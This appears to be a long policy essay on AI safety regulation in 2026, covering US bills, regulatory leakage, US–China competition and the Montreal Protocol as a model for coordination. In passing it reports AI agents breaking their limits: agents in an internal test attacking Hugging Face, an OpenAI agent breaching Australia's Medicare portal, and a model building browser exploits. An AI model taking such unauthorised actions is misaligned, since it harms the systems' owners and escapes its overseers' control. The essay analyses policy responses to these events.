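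Few of these champions were newly persuaded. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote that he had spent four years learning about AI and had heard warnings of an existential threat for much of that time. Obernolte and Trahan had a draft before the Hugging Face attack became known. The elixir deaths of 1937 similarly strengthened people who already wanted a law. Support from Republicans such as Kennedy and Maloy is more surprising, because the president of their own party had resisted new rules.

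Anthropic had long been the developer most willing to support regulation, but the draft federal bill it had been showing to legislators was criticised as weak after Politico published it on 16 October. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was. Four days later, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

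The episode offers some evidence about Anthropic's motives, which its support for SB 53 had left unclear. A rule that let the government halt a release would hurt Anthropic as much as any rival, and when the company had the chance to write the rule, it reportedly left that power weak. A charitable reading is that it wanted a rule Republicans would pass. But it was also ten days from filing to go public, and a law that could stop its next product would have worried investors.

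### How much had changed by December

Hashim and colleagues were hopeful, writing that in a few months vague calls to do something about AI had become substantive bills. There is good evidence that what politicians will propose has shifted. In 2024 a governor vetoed a bill that asked developers for audits and reasonable care, after members of Congress from his own party urged him to. Three proposals in Congress in 2026 would let the federal government block an AI model, and one has a Republican sponsor.

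It is harder to say how much of this the incidents caused. Anger at data centres, the approaching midterm elections and warnings from the companies' own staff added to the pressure to act, and Congress was already moving before July. The best evidence of the incidents' own effect is the content of the proposals. Emergency powers to halt a model, tests before internal use and liability for what an agent does unasked all respond quite closely to the summer's events.

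Yet proposing a bill is easy, and Congress enacts only a few per cent of those introduced. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and all its unfinished bills lapse with it, so the sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control both houses, which should help, but they will still need 60 votes to pass most bills in the Senate and two thirds of each house to override a veto. Trump could justify a veto by arguing that the companies have already promised to do much of what the bills require.

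The pledges may therefore delay a law. He signed the accord two weeks after senators had demanded a vote and one day before Hawley's hearing. Nobody has shown that he or the companies meant it to relieve the pressure, and its clause about eventual legislation is slight evidence that they did not. The accord could make a federal audit law easier to pass, because a company that has already hired an auditor has less to lose from a law that requires one. Illinois passed its audit law easily after California had made safety plans compulsory, probably for that reason. But the accord could also make the harder provisions, such as the power to block a release, look unnecessary.

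It is too early to conclude that warnings without deaths fail to prompt action. Congress took about eight months to act after the elixir poisonings, and eight months from OpenAI's admission would be late March 2027.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November his government was planning tougher rules. Such rules were politically easier for Australia than for Congress, because the companies that would bear most of the cost are American and employ few Australian voters. But Australia would have to enforce them against a developer whose laboratories, models and executives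 are abroad.

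## The objection that AI rules only move the risk abroad

The agent that breached Australia's Medicare portal belonged to an American company, so American rules might have protected Australians who had no say in them. A larger danger, such as a virus made with a chatbot's help, would also spread to countries where nobody used the chatbot. Preventing an AI catastrophe is therefore a global public good, which means it protects people in every country whether or not their government helped.

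No world government can tax countries to pay for protection against AI catastrophes, so each country is tempted to free-ride on the others' rules. AI rules also face regulatory leakage, in which the risky activity moves to places without the rule or grows faster there. Opponents of American AI laws argue that leakage would cancel most of the benefit, or even leave everyone in more danger.

### Barrett's three types

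In his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett sorted global public goods by how many countries must act to supply them. In a review of the book, Anomaly (2009) describes a spectrum from goods one country can supply alone to goods that need every country.

Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* gives an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 25 years as an example of the first kind. One country could deflect it, and would gain so much that it would pay for the whole job if it had to. At the other end is smallpox, which killed more than a million people a year. Health workers could wipe it out only by stopping it everywhere, including Somalia, which had the last endemic case in 1977. Slowing climate change falls in between, because it depends on the total that all countries emit.

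| Type | Success depends on | Example | Parts of AI safety that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The country that does most | Deflecting an asteroid | Inventing a reliable way to control advanced AI |
| Sum of efforts | What all countries do together | Slowing climate change | Safety research, records of incidents |
| Weakest link | The country that does least | Eradicating smallpox | Keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, or under human control |

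In 2025 Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues applied the same three types to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, an Oxford-led paper. They classed technical breakthroughs as best effort, shared standards for assessing safety as sum of efforts, and basic monitoring wherever anyone develops AI as weakest link. They also warned that developers may move to places with lighter rules, which they call "regulatory flight".

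Even the best safety method often protects people only if the least careful groups use it too. Doctors had a smallpox vaccine for nearly two centuries before they eradicated the disease. Similarly, a laboratory could publish a method for controlling AI, and a careless rival could ignore it. This problem is smaller for AI than for smallpox because few countries can train the most capable models, but more will be able to as computing gets cheaper.

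Blomquist and colleagues point to another difficulty, which they call the safety-capability paradox. A tool that helps people understand a model may also help them build a stronger one, so a government may keep it from rivals even though sharing it would make everyone safer. They think incident plans, shutdown mechanisms and some testing methods are easier to share.

### One rule in two countries

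Suppose two equal countries, A and B, each consider a rule that costs $100 million a year. Each rule prevents $150 million in harm, half of it in A and half in B. The table gives each country's yearly gain or loss.

| | B adopts the rule | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts the rule** | A gains $50 million, B gains $50 million | A loses $25 million, B gains $75 million |
| **A does not** | A gains $75 million, B loses $25 million | Neither gains anything |

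A and B are each $25 million better off without the rule, whatever the other does. So neither adopts it, though both would gain if both did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Barrett (1999) notes that if countries play it only once, with no authority above them, they fail to supply the common good. Countries that deal with each other for years have a better chance of cooperating, because each can threaten to drop its rule if the other cheats. To do this, each needs a way to find out whether the other has cheated.

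Now suppose A is much larger, so that it receives 80 per cent of the benefit of either rule. A's own rule costs it $100 million and brings it $120 million, so A acts alone and B gets $30 million of protection for free. B still won't adopt its own rule, which would cost it $100 million and bring it only $30 million. But B's rule would bring A $120 million, so both would be better off if A paid B between $70 million and $120 million to adopt it.

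Leakage lowers what A gets for its money. With s as A's share of the benefit, V as the value of the harm prevented, L as the fraction that leakage cancels and C as the cost, A gains by acting alone when:

s × V × (1 − L) > C

This is Olson's test with a discount for leakage. In the example, A stops gaining once leakage passes about 17 per cent.

Whether a country gains from acting alone depends as much on the size of the disaster as on the size of the country. The invented rule from the background section saved 100 American lives a year because all million deaths fell in the United States. If those deaths were spread evenly across the world's population, about 4 per cent of the victims would be American, and the rule would be worth only $40 million a year to Americans, less than its $100 million cost. If the disaster killed 25 million people worldwide instead, the rule would again be worth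 $1 billion a year to Americans. Shulman and Thornley's case for acting alone works because the catastrophe they consider would kill more than half of all Americans.

### The argument about China

The debate in Washington is mostly about China. At Senator Hawley's hearing on 30 September 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described companies putting AI systems in charge of building their successors. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, answered that policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put the country at a disadvantage if China set no similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican who also wanted stronger safeguards, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause."

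Their worry is stronger if the same AI research is more dangerous in some places than others, which the two-country example doesn't allow for. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, does the same damage wherever a factory emits it. Suppose the invented rule, which cuts 1,000 expected deaths a year to 900, also shifts 5 per cent of frontier development to foreign companies that are three times as dangerous as domestic ones without the rule. The work that stays would cause 855 expected deaths a year and the work that moves would cause 150, for a total of 1,005. The rule would then cost $100 million a year and slightly increase expected deaths.

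If the foreign companies were no more dangerous than American ones were before the rule, the total would be 905 deaths, and leakage would cancel only a twentieth of the benefit. So the objection depends on how much development would move abroad and how careless the people who took it over would be.

Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, challenged the second of these. Liu reported that Gallego found it hard to believe a country that had severely restricted the internet and social media would let AI agents "go crazy" in its controlled economy.

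### How close Chinese developers are

The American lead in publicly available models is short. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on a common index. On 3 December the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download, was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A closed American model had reached the same score 93 days earlier, which was 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

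If a law made American developers wait 30 days for approval before each release and nothing else changed, their 93-day lead would shrink to 63 days. If Chinese developers kept progressing at the old American speed, a rule that permanently slowed American progress by a tenth would erase the lead in about two and a half years, soon enough to worry legislators.

The index covers only models on public release, and American laboratories have stronger ones in private. The gap is also wider for hacking, one of the abilities that catastrophe-specific rules cover. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model for hacking, China's GLM-5.3, scored where closed models had stood half a year before. In July the British and American governments' testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*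 (NIST, 2026). One of their tests measured whether a model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for top American models.

A model that is behind the leading ones can still be dangerous. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. An American rule delays misuse of this kind only for the months until somebody else publishes an equally capable model, but software companies can use that time to fix flaws.

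The two countries are much further apart in computing power. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about a quarter as many as Nvidia in 2026, and its newest chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) therefore estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia this year and stay about four years behind until 2030. They attribute much of this gap to American export controls, which keep the machines for making the densest chips out of China.

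China is short of chips rather than buildings. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count 56 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in the United States and over 24 in China, a much smaller gap than in AI computing.

Chinese developers have thus stayed a few months behind with a small fraction of the computing power. One likely reason is that a follower needs fewer resources than a leader, because it can copy published methods and skip the experiments that failed. If so, a rule that slowed American developers would also slow the Chinese ones, at least until they caught up. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is, but the two-and-a-half-year calculation looks too pessimistic because it assumed the Chinese pace would not change.

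### China's own rules

Gallego was right that China regulates AI. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to register its algorithm and, in many cases, pass a security assessment first. That is closer to approval before release than anything American federal law required of chatbots at the time.

However, these rules mainly control what chatbots tell people, and they exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a company's internal test, and a similar test in China would fall outside the 2023 rules. A government framework published in 2024 listed loss of control and help with weapons among the risks of AI, but it was guidance without penalties. So a careful American company would be competing with regulated rivals, though their government might check for different things.

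Some restraint comes from the companies themselves. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot measured its model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before release. The account comes from Moonshot itself, and people who download a model can sometimes train such skills back in. Even so, Moonshot's decision is hard to reconcile with the assumption that Chinese developers will do whatever American law forbids.

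### What happened in California and Europe

More than a year after SB 53 became law, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta still have their headquarters around San Francisco. This is only weak evidence against leakage, because the law requires little of them. They would also have gained little by moving, since a Texas company that sold its models to Californians would probably still have had to comply.

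The European Union's AI Act is a harder test of whether rules push AI development abroad, because it is stricter than California's SB 53. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market has had duties under the act, wherever they are based. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, or $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

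A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply with the Act. Most major AI companies agreed to follow it, according to the London think tank Chatham House. The first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused to sign, and no leading Chinese developer was on the list. The code therefore mainly covered companies that were already writing safety plans, but did not cover the ones the senators worry about. Companies that refuse to sign must still comply with the Act.

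Companies did keep some products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld a version of its Llama model that could process images, and Apple delayed its iPhone AI features there until the following spring. But Meta objected chiefly to privacy law, and Apple to competition law. Europeans lost out in both cases, but the risk did not move, because the companies had built the products in America and sold them elsewhere regardless. Europe's experience is also little evidence of whether strict rules drive developers out, since few frontier developers were there to begin with.

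Fear of leakage has had a clearer effect than leakage itself. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) writes that France first proposed extending the EU AI Act to general-purpose models, then joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules about 18 months later. In the meantime, the French company Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, the former minister Cédric O, warned that the cost of compliance "could kill Mistral". The rules survived in a weaker form. The European Commission also withdrew a proposed law on AI liability in early 2025, though Kraus attributes the wider retreat partly to American pressure and industry lobbying.

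### What carbon leakage suggests

Economists have studied the same fear about climate policy for decades. They measure carbon leakage as the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home. In 2014 Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion pooled 25 studies, most of which simulated what a carbon price would do, and found average leakage of about 14 per cent, or about 6 per cent with a charge on the carbon in imports.

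Studies done after climate rules took effect have mostly found less leakage. In 2019 Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no evidence that the EU's carbon market had caused leakage from European manufacturing. However, the market had put little pressure on firms, because prices were low and the industries most likely to leave received many free permits. In 2015 Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr found more leakage. After countries took on targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, they imported about 8 per cent more carbon in goods from countries without targets.

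Country A in the example still gains about $3 million a year from acting alone if leakage is 14 per cent, but it loses $10 million if leakage is 25 per cent, near the top of Branger and Quirion's range. Most rules that are worth several times their cost would still be worthwhile at either rate.

These numbers can't safely be applied to AI. Moving a steelworks takes years, while an AI developer can rent computing power in another country within days, if any is available. But a frontier developer also depends on a few thousand researchers, who may not want to emigrate. The main worry is different too. Carbon rules might make a factory relocate, whereas AI rules might let a rival already abroad overtake the regulated developer, an effect that no study of cement or steel has measured.

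### Three replies, and where they fail

One argument for acting alone is that the United States is large enough to benefit even if other countries do nothing. Olson called a group "privileged" if one member gains enough to supply a public good by itself, and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might be in that position on AI. For the largest disasters, a rule whose benefits are ten times its costs would still return twice its costs if 80 per cent of the risk reduction were lost to leakage. The argument fails for disasters whose victims are mostly foreign, and wherever the work would move to people careless enough to raise the total risk. Blomquist and colleagues add that great powers acting separately may also speed up the race between them.

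Another reply is that a country with rich customers can demand tests of every model that companies sell there, as the EU does, so developers who want those customers can't avoid the tests by moving abroad. The ozone treaty similarly restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Such rules have less effect on a company whose customers are in its home country, as most customers of Moonshot's rivals are, and hardly any on a model that people download for free. They also miss models that a developer uses only internally. Other governments have not copied Europe's law, and Chatham House observes that the "Brussels effect", in which EU standards spread around the world, has yet to appear in AI.

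The strongest reply is that a government could deny chips to any country that offered itself as a haven from safety rules, if it had influence over Nvidia, which designs most of the best ones, and TSMC, which makes them in Taiwan. Such a country could not easily turn to China, because Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad, as Shilov (2026) reported in September in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. This makes it much harder for AI development to move to a third country.

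Chip controls have had less effect on China. Export controls have left Chinese developers with a tenth of the world's AI computing power, but their best public model is still only three months behind. The controls also give China a reason to make its own chips, though Somala and Bye doubt that its chipmaking machines will be ready before 2030. A government that uses chip controls to win a race may also find it awkward to use them to enforce a common safety rule.

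Companies face the same temptation as countries. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that Anthropic has allowed itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. That is sensible if the safeguards would no longer prevent anything. But if every company adopts such a clause, safeguards across the industry can fall to the level of the least careful company.

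### Whether governments could bind each other

An agreement between the United States and China would remove most of the objection. In a summary of its research, Chatham House calls binding, enforceable coordination on many aspects of AI "close to impossible" at present. The United States sees no reason to accept limits by treaty when it could regulate its companies at home, and China will not let outsiders inspect its models or how it trains them. Smaller countries want access to the technology more than they want rules. Chatham House expects rapid progress only after a crisis, as Chernobyl led to new international norms on nuclear safety, but warns that rules written in a crisis may be bad.

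The argument fits what has happened so far, since the incidents of 2026 produced pledges and bills in Washington but no treaty. It is weaker as a forecast, because Chatham House itself thinks limited coordination is possible in narrow areas, and there is a precedent. President Biden and President Xi reached an understanding on limiting AI's part in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and their officials met in Geneva to talk about AI, without either country having to open a laboratory to outsiders.

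Mengesha proposes another measure that needs little trust. Developers, cloud companies and governments would file plans for responding to particular kinds of accident, and a public body would check the plans for gaps. He cites experiments in which people had to contribute to a common fund to avert a disaster. When nobody knew how much would be enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. Knowing what the others intend might reduce that uncertainty, though a government could still lie about its plans.

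Checking may also be easier than Chatham House implies, at least for computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite photographs to study one of China's largest AI sites without anyone's permission. They counted the cooling units on the roofs and worked out how much heat these could remove. From that and Huawei's sales, they estimated that the site was running the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site. But the plausible range was 36,000 to 141,000, so a country could hide a lot of computing power within the error. Photographs of roofs also can't show what the chips are training, or whether anyone has tested it.

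## The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known case of governments binding each other to act on a global danger. It limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Its 198 members have phased out 99.5 per cent of those chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. They did so despite the temptation to leave the cuts to others and the risk that production would move to countries outside the treaty.

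### From spray cans to a treaty

Most of the damage to the ozone layer came from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers first used in refrigerators because they were nonflammable and nontoxic, and later used mostly in aerosol cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone. More ultraviolet light would then reach the ground and cause skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. An executive of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told senators that the idea was "purely speculative" (Cass Sunstein, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, 2007).

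Americans still cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. Sunstein suggests that they did so because skin cancer is easy to picture and spray cans are easy to give up. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in most aerosols. European governments preferred voluntary codes, partly because Britain earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs. When American negotiators asked for international controls in 1983, they proposed an aerosol ban like the one American companies already obeyed, which would have cost Americans little.

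In March 1985 countries signed a framework treaty in Vienna that required no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later British scientists published evidence of a "hole" over Antarctica, where ozone had fallen by 40 per cent since 1957. The United States also warned that year that ozone might suddenly collapse, which European leaders called scare-mongering. The hole persuaded people more than the worst-case theory did, because satellites could photograph it.

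More than sixty countries met in Montreal in September 1987. The United States wanted a 95 per cent cut in CFCs and the Europeans wanted a freeze, and they settled on a 50 per cent cut by 1998. Scientists were still arguing about what had caused the ozone hole, and an expert panel set up by NASA did not name CFCs as the main cause until 1988. There were no identifiable victims either, because doctors cannot tell which skin cancers are due to thinner ozone. The comet that hit Jupiter in 1994 also moved governments to act, though it hurt nobody.

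### Why acting alone was worth it for the United States

The Reagan administration disliked costly environmental rules, and its budget office argued against deep cuts. Sunstein reports that a study by the president's economic advisers helped to settle the dispute, because it found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. The EPA's own estimates, in 1985 dollars, pointed the same way:

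| | No controls | United States acts alone | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |
| Benefit to Americans | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Cost to Americans | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |

Acting alone would mostly have delayed the damage, because other countries' growing use of CFCs would have destroyed nearly as much ozone by 2100. But the delay would have prevented some cancers over several generations, so the benefit would still have been about 65 times the cost, compared with 170 times under the treaty.

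These figures depend heavily on assumptions. The EPA projected more than five million American skin cancer deaths by 2165 without controls, and it gave unusually high weight to harm in the distant future. Sunstein also gives worldwide estimates, based on a 1997 Canadian study, in which the treaty prevents about 333,500 skin cancer deaths by 2060 and its benefits are about five times its costs. Still, the United States would have had a case for acting alone even if the EPA had overstated the benefit fiftyfold.

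Sunstein concludes that national self-interest explains most of the American position. The economists' study probably had more effect on how far the government would go than on whether it supported controls, because American negotiators had already been asking for them for four years. CFCs also differed from the rare disasters that catastrophe-specific rules aim at, because the EPA expected the harm to happen without controls. Its estimates therefore did not rest on a tiny probability that critics could dispute.

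### Why DuPont changed sides

In 1986 DuPont came out in favour of an international limit on CFCs, and it later promised to stop making them. Sunstein writes that the reasons remain unclear, but he lists several compatible ones. CFCs were not especially profitable and brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue. The ozone hole had also made them an embarrassment. American producers had made progress on substitutes, partly because the aerosol ban had already taken much of their market. They expected to beat foreign rivals at making the new chemicals.

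A substitute that costs more than the original sells badly unless the law restricts the original. DuPont had cut back its research on CFC substitutes around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely. Suppose a company can make a CFC for $1 a kilogram and a safe replacement for $3. If every country bans the CFC, customers have to pay $3, and the company that has the replacement ready takes the market. If only some countries ban it, rivals elsewhere go on selling the CFC at $1. DuPont therefore warned that an agreement needed to include as many countries as possible, to keep production from moving to those outside it.

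Britain's main producer, Imperial Chemical Industries, fought controls for years before making the same calculation. By 1990 it saw commercial opportunities in substitutes, and the European Community was asking for a complete phase-out.

American regulators began with a use of CFCs that was easy to replace. Their partial ban gave American companies a reason to look for other replacements, and companies that had them gained from a wider ban. When these companies changed sides, they removed the organised opposition that Olson and Wilson would have expected to defeat such a rule.

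### How the treaty made staying out expensive

The treaty restricted trade with countries that had not joined. Members had to stop importing CFCs from these countries within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. The economist Scott Barrett has long argued that these restrictions were what kept countries from free-riding.

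An invented example, loosely based on Barrett's analysis, shows how the trade ban worked. One country must decide whether to join the treaty, and there are 100 others. Giving up CFCs would cost it $20 million a year, after counting the benefit to its own people. Other countries' cuts protect it whether it joins or not, so without a trade ban it is always $20 million a year better off outside. Suppose the ban stops all trade in these goods between members and outsiders, and that trade with each other country is worth $1 million a year.

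| Other countries that have joined | Loss if it joins | Loss if it stays out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $120 million | nothing | Stay out |
| 30 | $90 million | $30 million | Stay out |
| 60 | $60 million | $60 million | Either |
| 90 | $30 million | $90 million | Join |
| 100 | $20 million | $100 million | Join |

A country that joins after 30 others pays the $20 million and loses its trade with the 70 outside the treaty. Once more than 60 have joined, staying out costs more than joining, and each new member raises the cost of staying out. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* similarly describes the real ban as a tipping point beyond which countries had little choice.

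The same table shows the ban's weakness, which is that no country wants to go first. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) finds that tying trade to a public good produces at best a coordination game, in which each country does best by doing what most others do. The outcome is therefore stable whether every country joins or none does.

Three other features helped countries past that point. The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries that together used two thirds of the world's CFCs had ratified it, so early members did not have to cut production while large users stayed out. Developing countries that used little got ten extra years before their cuts began. In 1990 members also agreed on a fund to pay poorer countries' costs, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined, which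 both did by 1992. In the example, paying each newcomer its $20 million would lower the tipping point from 60 countries to 50. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) points out that rich countries could afford such payments because the benefits were much larger than the costs.

The limits could also become stricter without a new treaty. A large majority of members could vote to tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list, and the change then bound every member. In 1990 members replaced the 50 per cent cut with a full phase-out by 2000. Adding a new chemical took an amendment, which each country had to ratify. In 2016 members used an amendment to add hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many products. HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but they trap heat, and their use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year.

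The 2016 amendment, agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, needed only 20 ratifications to take effect. Its trade ban needed 70 and does not start until 2033, perhaps because the negotiators wanted to pass the tipping point first. By October 2026, 175 countries had ratified the amendment, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

It is hard to tell which feature mattered most. Sunstein stresses that many countries cut CFCs sooner and further than the treaty required, which suggests that the rich ones needed little coercion. Barrett gives more weight to enforcement and to the danger of production moving abroad. China and India, which had objected that rich countries caused the problem, joined after they were offered money, but they also faced the trade ban. Because every country eventually joined, nobody can compare members with countries that never did.

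### Cheating in eastern China

By 2010 members had reported that production of CFC-11, used mainly in insulating foam, had practically ended. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, an American government scientist, reported that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, since 2012, which meant that somebody was making the chemical again. The next year a team led by Matthew Rigby used air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mostly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam makers who said they used CFC-11 because it was cheap.

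China tightened inspections and prosecuted some producers. In 2021 two studies found that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and that emissions from eastern China had returned to their pre-2013 level. The treaty therefore worked, although countries' own reports had missed the cheating for about five years and its discovery depended on instruments that the cheats could not influence.

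It was also a fairly easy test of the treaty. No country put trade sanctions on China, and its government had little reason to protect some illegal foam factories. A government that was itself cheating to get something it valued highly would be harder to stop.

Scientists also measure more HFC-23, a strong greenhouse gas, in the air than countries report, and the gap is still unexplained. At their November 2026 meeting, members encouraged each other to share measurements voluntarily but could not agree on new monitoring stations or stronger measures against illegal trade. They did agree to give the fund a $695 million budget for 2027 to 2029.

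### How far the ozone layer has recovered

The most recent full scientific assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). The next assessment was due at the end of 2026. The level of ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared.

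Weather affects the ozone hole, so any single year is a poor guide to its recovery. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, because unusually strong winds around Antarctica trapped cold air. But NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, reported that it would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

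An exemption may now be slowing the recovery. The treaty does not limit ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other chemicals, because its drafters assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that these emissions are delaying the recovery. Together with debris from spacecraft, they could delay it by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

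### What would carry over to AI

The flexible schedule is the easiest part to copy. An AI agreement could begin with a modest requirement, such as reporting serious incidents, and let members tighten it by vote as evidence came in. That would ease the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe, since governments would not have to choose between a strict treaty now and none at all. Members of the ozone treaty must review its limits at least every four years, which might be too slow for AI. But they can act sooner, and they moved from agreeing on a 50 per cent cut to agreeing on a full phase-out in less than three years.

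The small number of producers is also promising for an AI agreement. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and a similarly small group of companies trains the most capable AI models. But every tonne of CFCs had to be manufactured, whereas thousands of people can copy an open-weight model from a single download. An agreement would therefore have to apply to developers before they published a model.

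The biggest difference from AI is that CFCs could be replaced. A refrigerator works about as well without them, so the world could give them up almost entirely. Nobody has a safe substitute for a frontier model that does the same work. Most catastrophe-specific rules require less than a phase-out, though, and for those the nearest equivalent to a substitute is a cheap, reliable safeguard, such as a test for dangerous abilities or a way to keep an agent under control. A developer that had one would gain from a law that made its rivals buy or build their own, just as DuPont gained from the CFC ban. Anthropic's support for requiring safety plans it already had looks like a mild version of this. Public money for safeguards might therefore turn some opponents of a rule into supporters, as well as make models safer.

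Measurement is harder for AI than for CFCs. Air carries CFCs across borders, so a station in Korea can detect emissions from a factory in Shandong, and scientists know roughly how much ozone each tonne destroys. An untested AI model leaves no similar trace for outsiders to detect.

CFCs also mattered little to the economy or to national power. The EPA's $21 billion figure was about 0.5 per cent of one year's American output, and military leaders did not think giving up CFCs would lose them a war. The American and Chinese governments both expect AI to bring wealth and military strength, so each would worry more about a rival cheating on an agreement. A single violation could also do more harm with AI, because one careless developer could in principle cause the whole disaster, while one illegal foam factory only slightly delays the ozone layer's recovery.

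### Chips as the trade ban

Advanced chips could play the part that trade in CFCs played in 1987, because their production depends on so few companies. These include Nvidia, TSMC and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If a few governments agreed to sell chips only to countries with safety rules, they would hardly need a tipping point, because they would already control the supply. A country that earned $1 billion a year from data centres using imported chips would accept a rule costing $100 million to keep access to them.

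Withholding chips from countries that stay out of an AI safety agreement would work best on those that want to host AI development and have no chip industry. It would work badly on China under current policy. The ozone treaty's trade ban drew countries in because it ended for any country that joined. American export controls apply to China whatever safety rules it adopts, so joining an agreement would bind China to the rules without getting it more chips. The United States could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, but that would strengthen a rival that is already close behind, a risk that lifting a ban on refrigerators did not carry.

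A threat to cut off chips must also be believable. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. The countries that impose them lose sales, and others may see them as disguised protectionism. Nvidia would lobby against any ban that closed a large market. A chip ban could also weaken over time, whereas the ozone treaty's trade ban grew stronger with each new member. Once Huawei could supply other countries, a government that refused the safety rules could buy from it instead.
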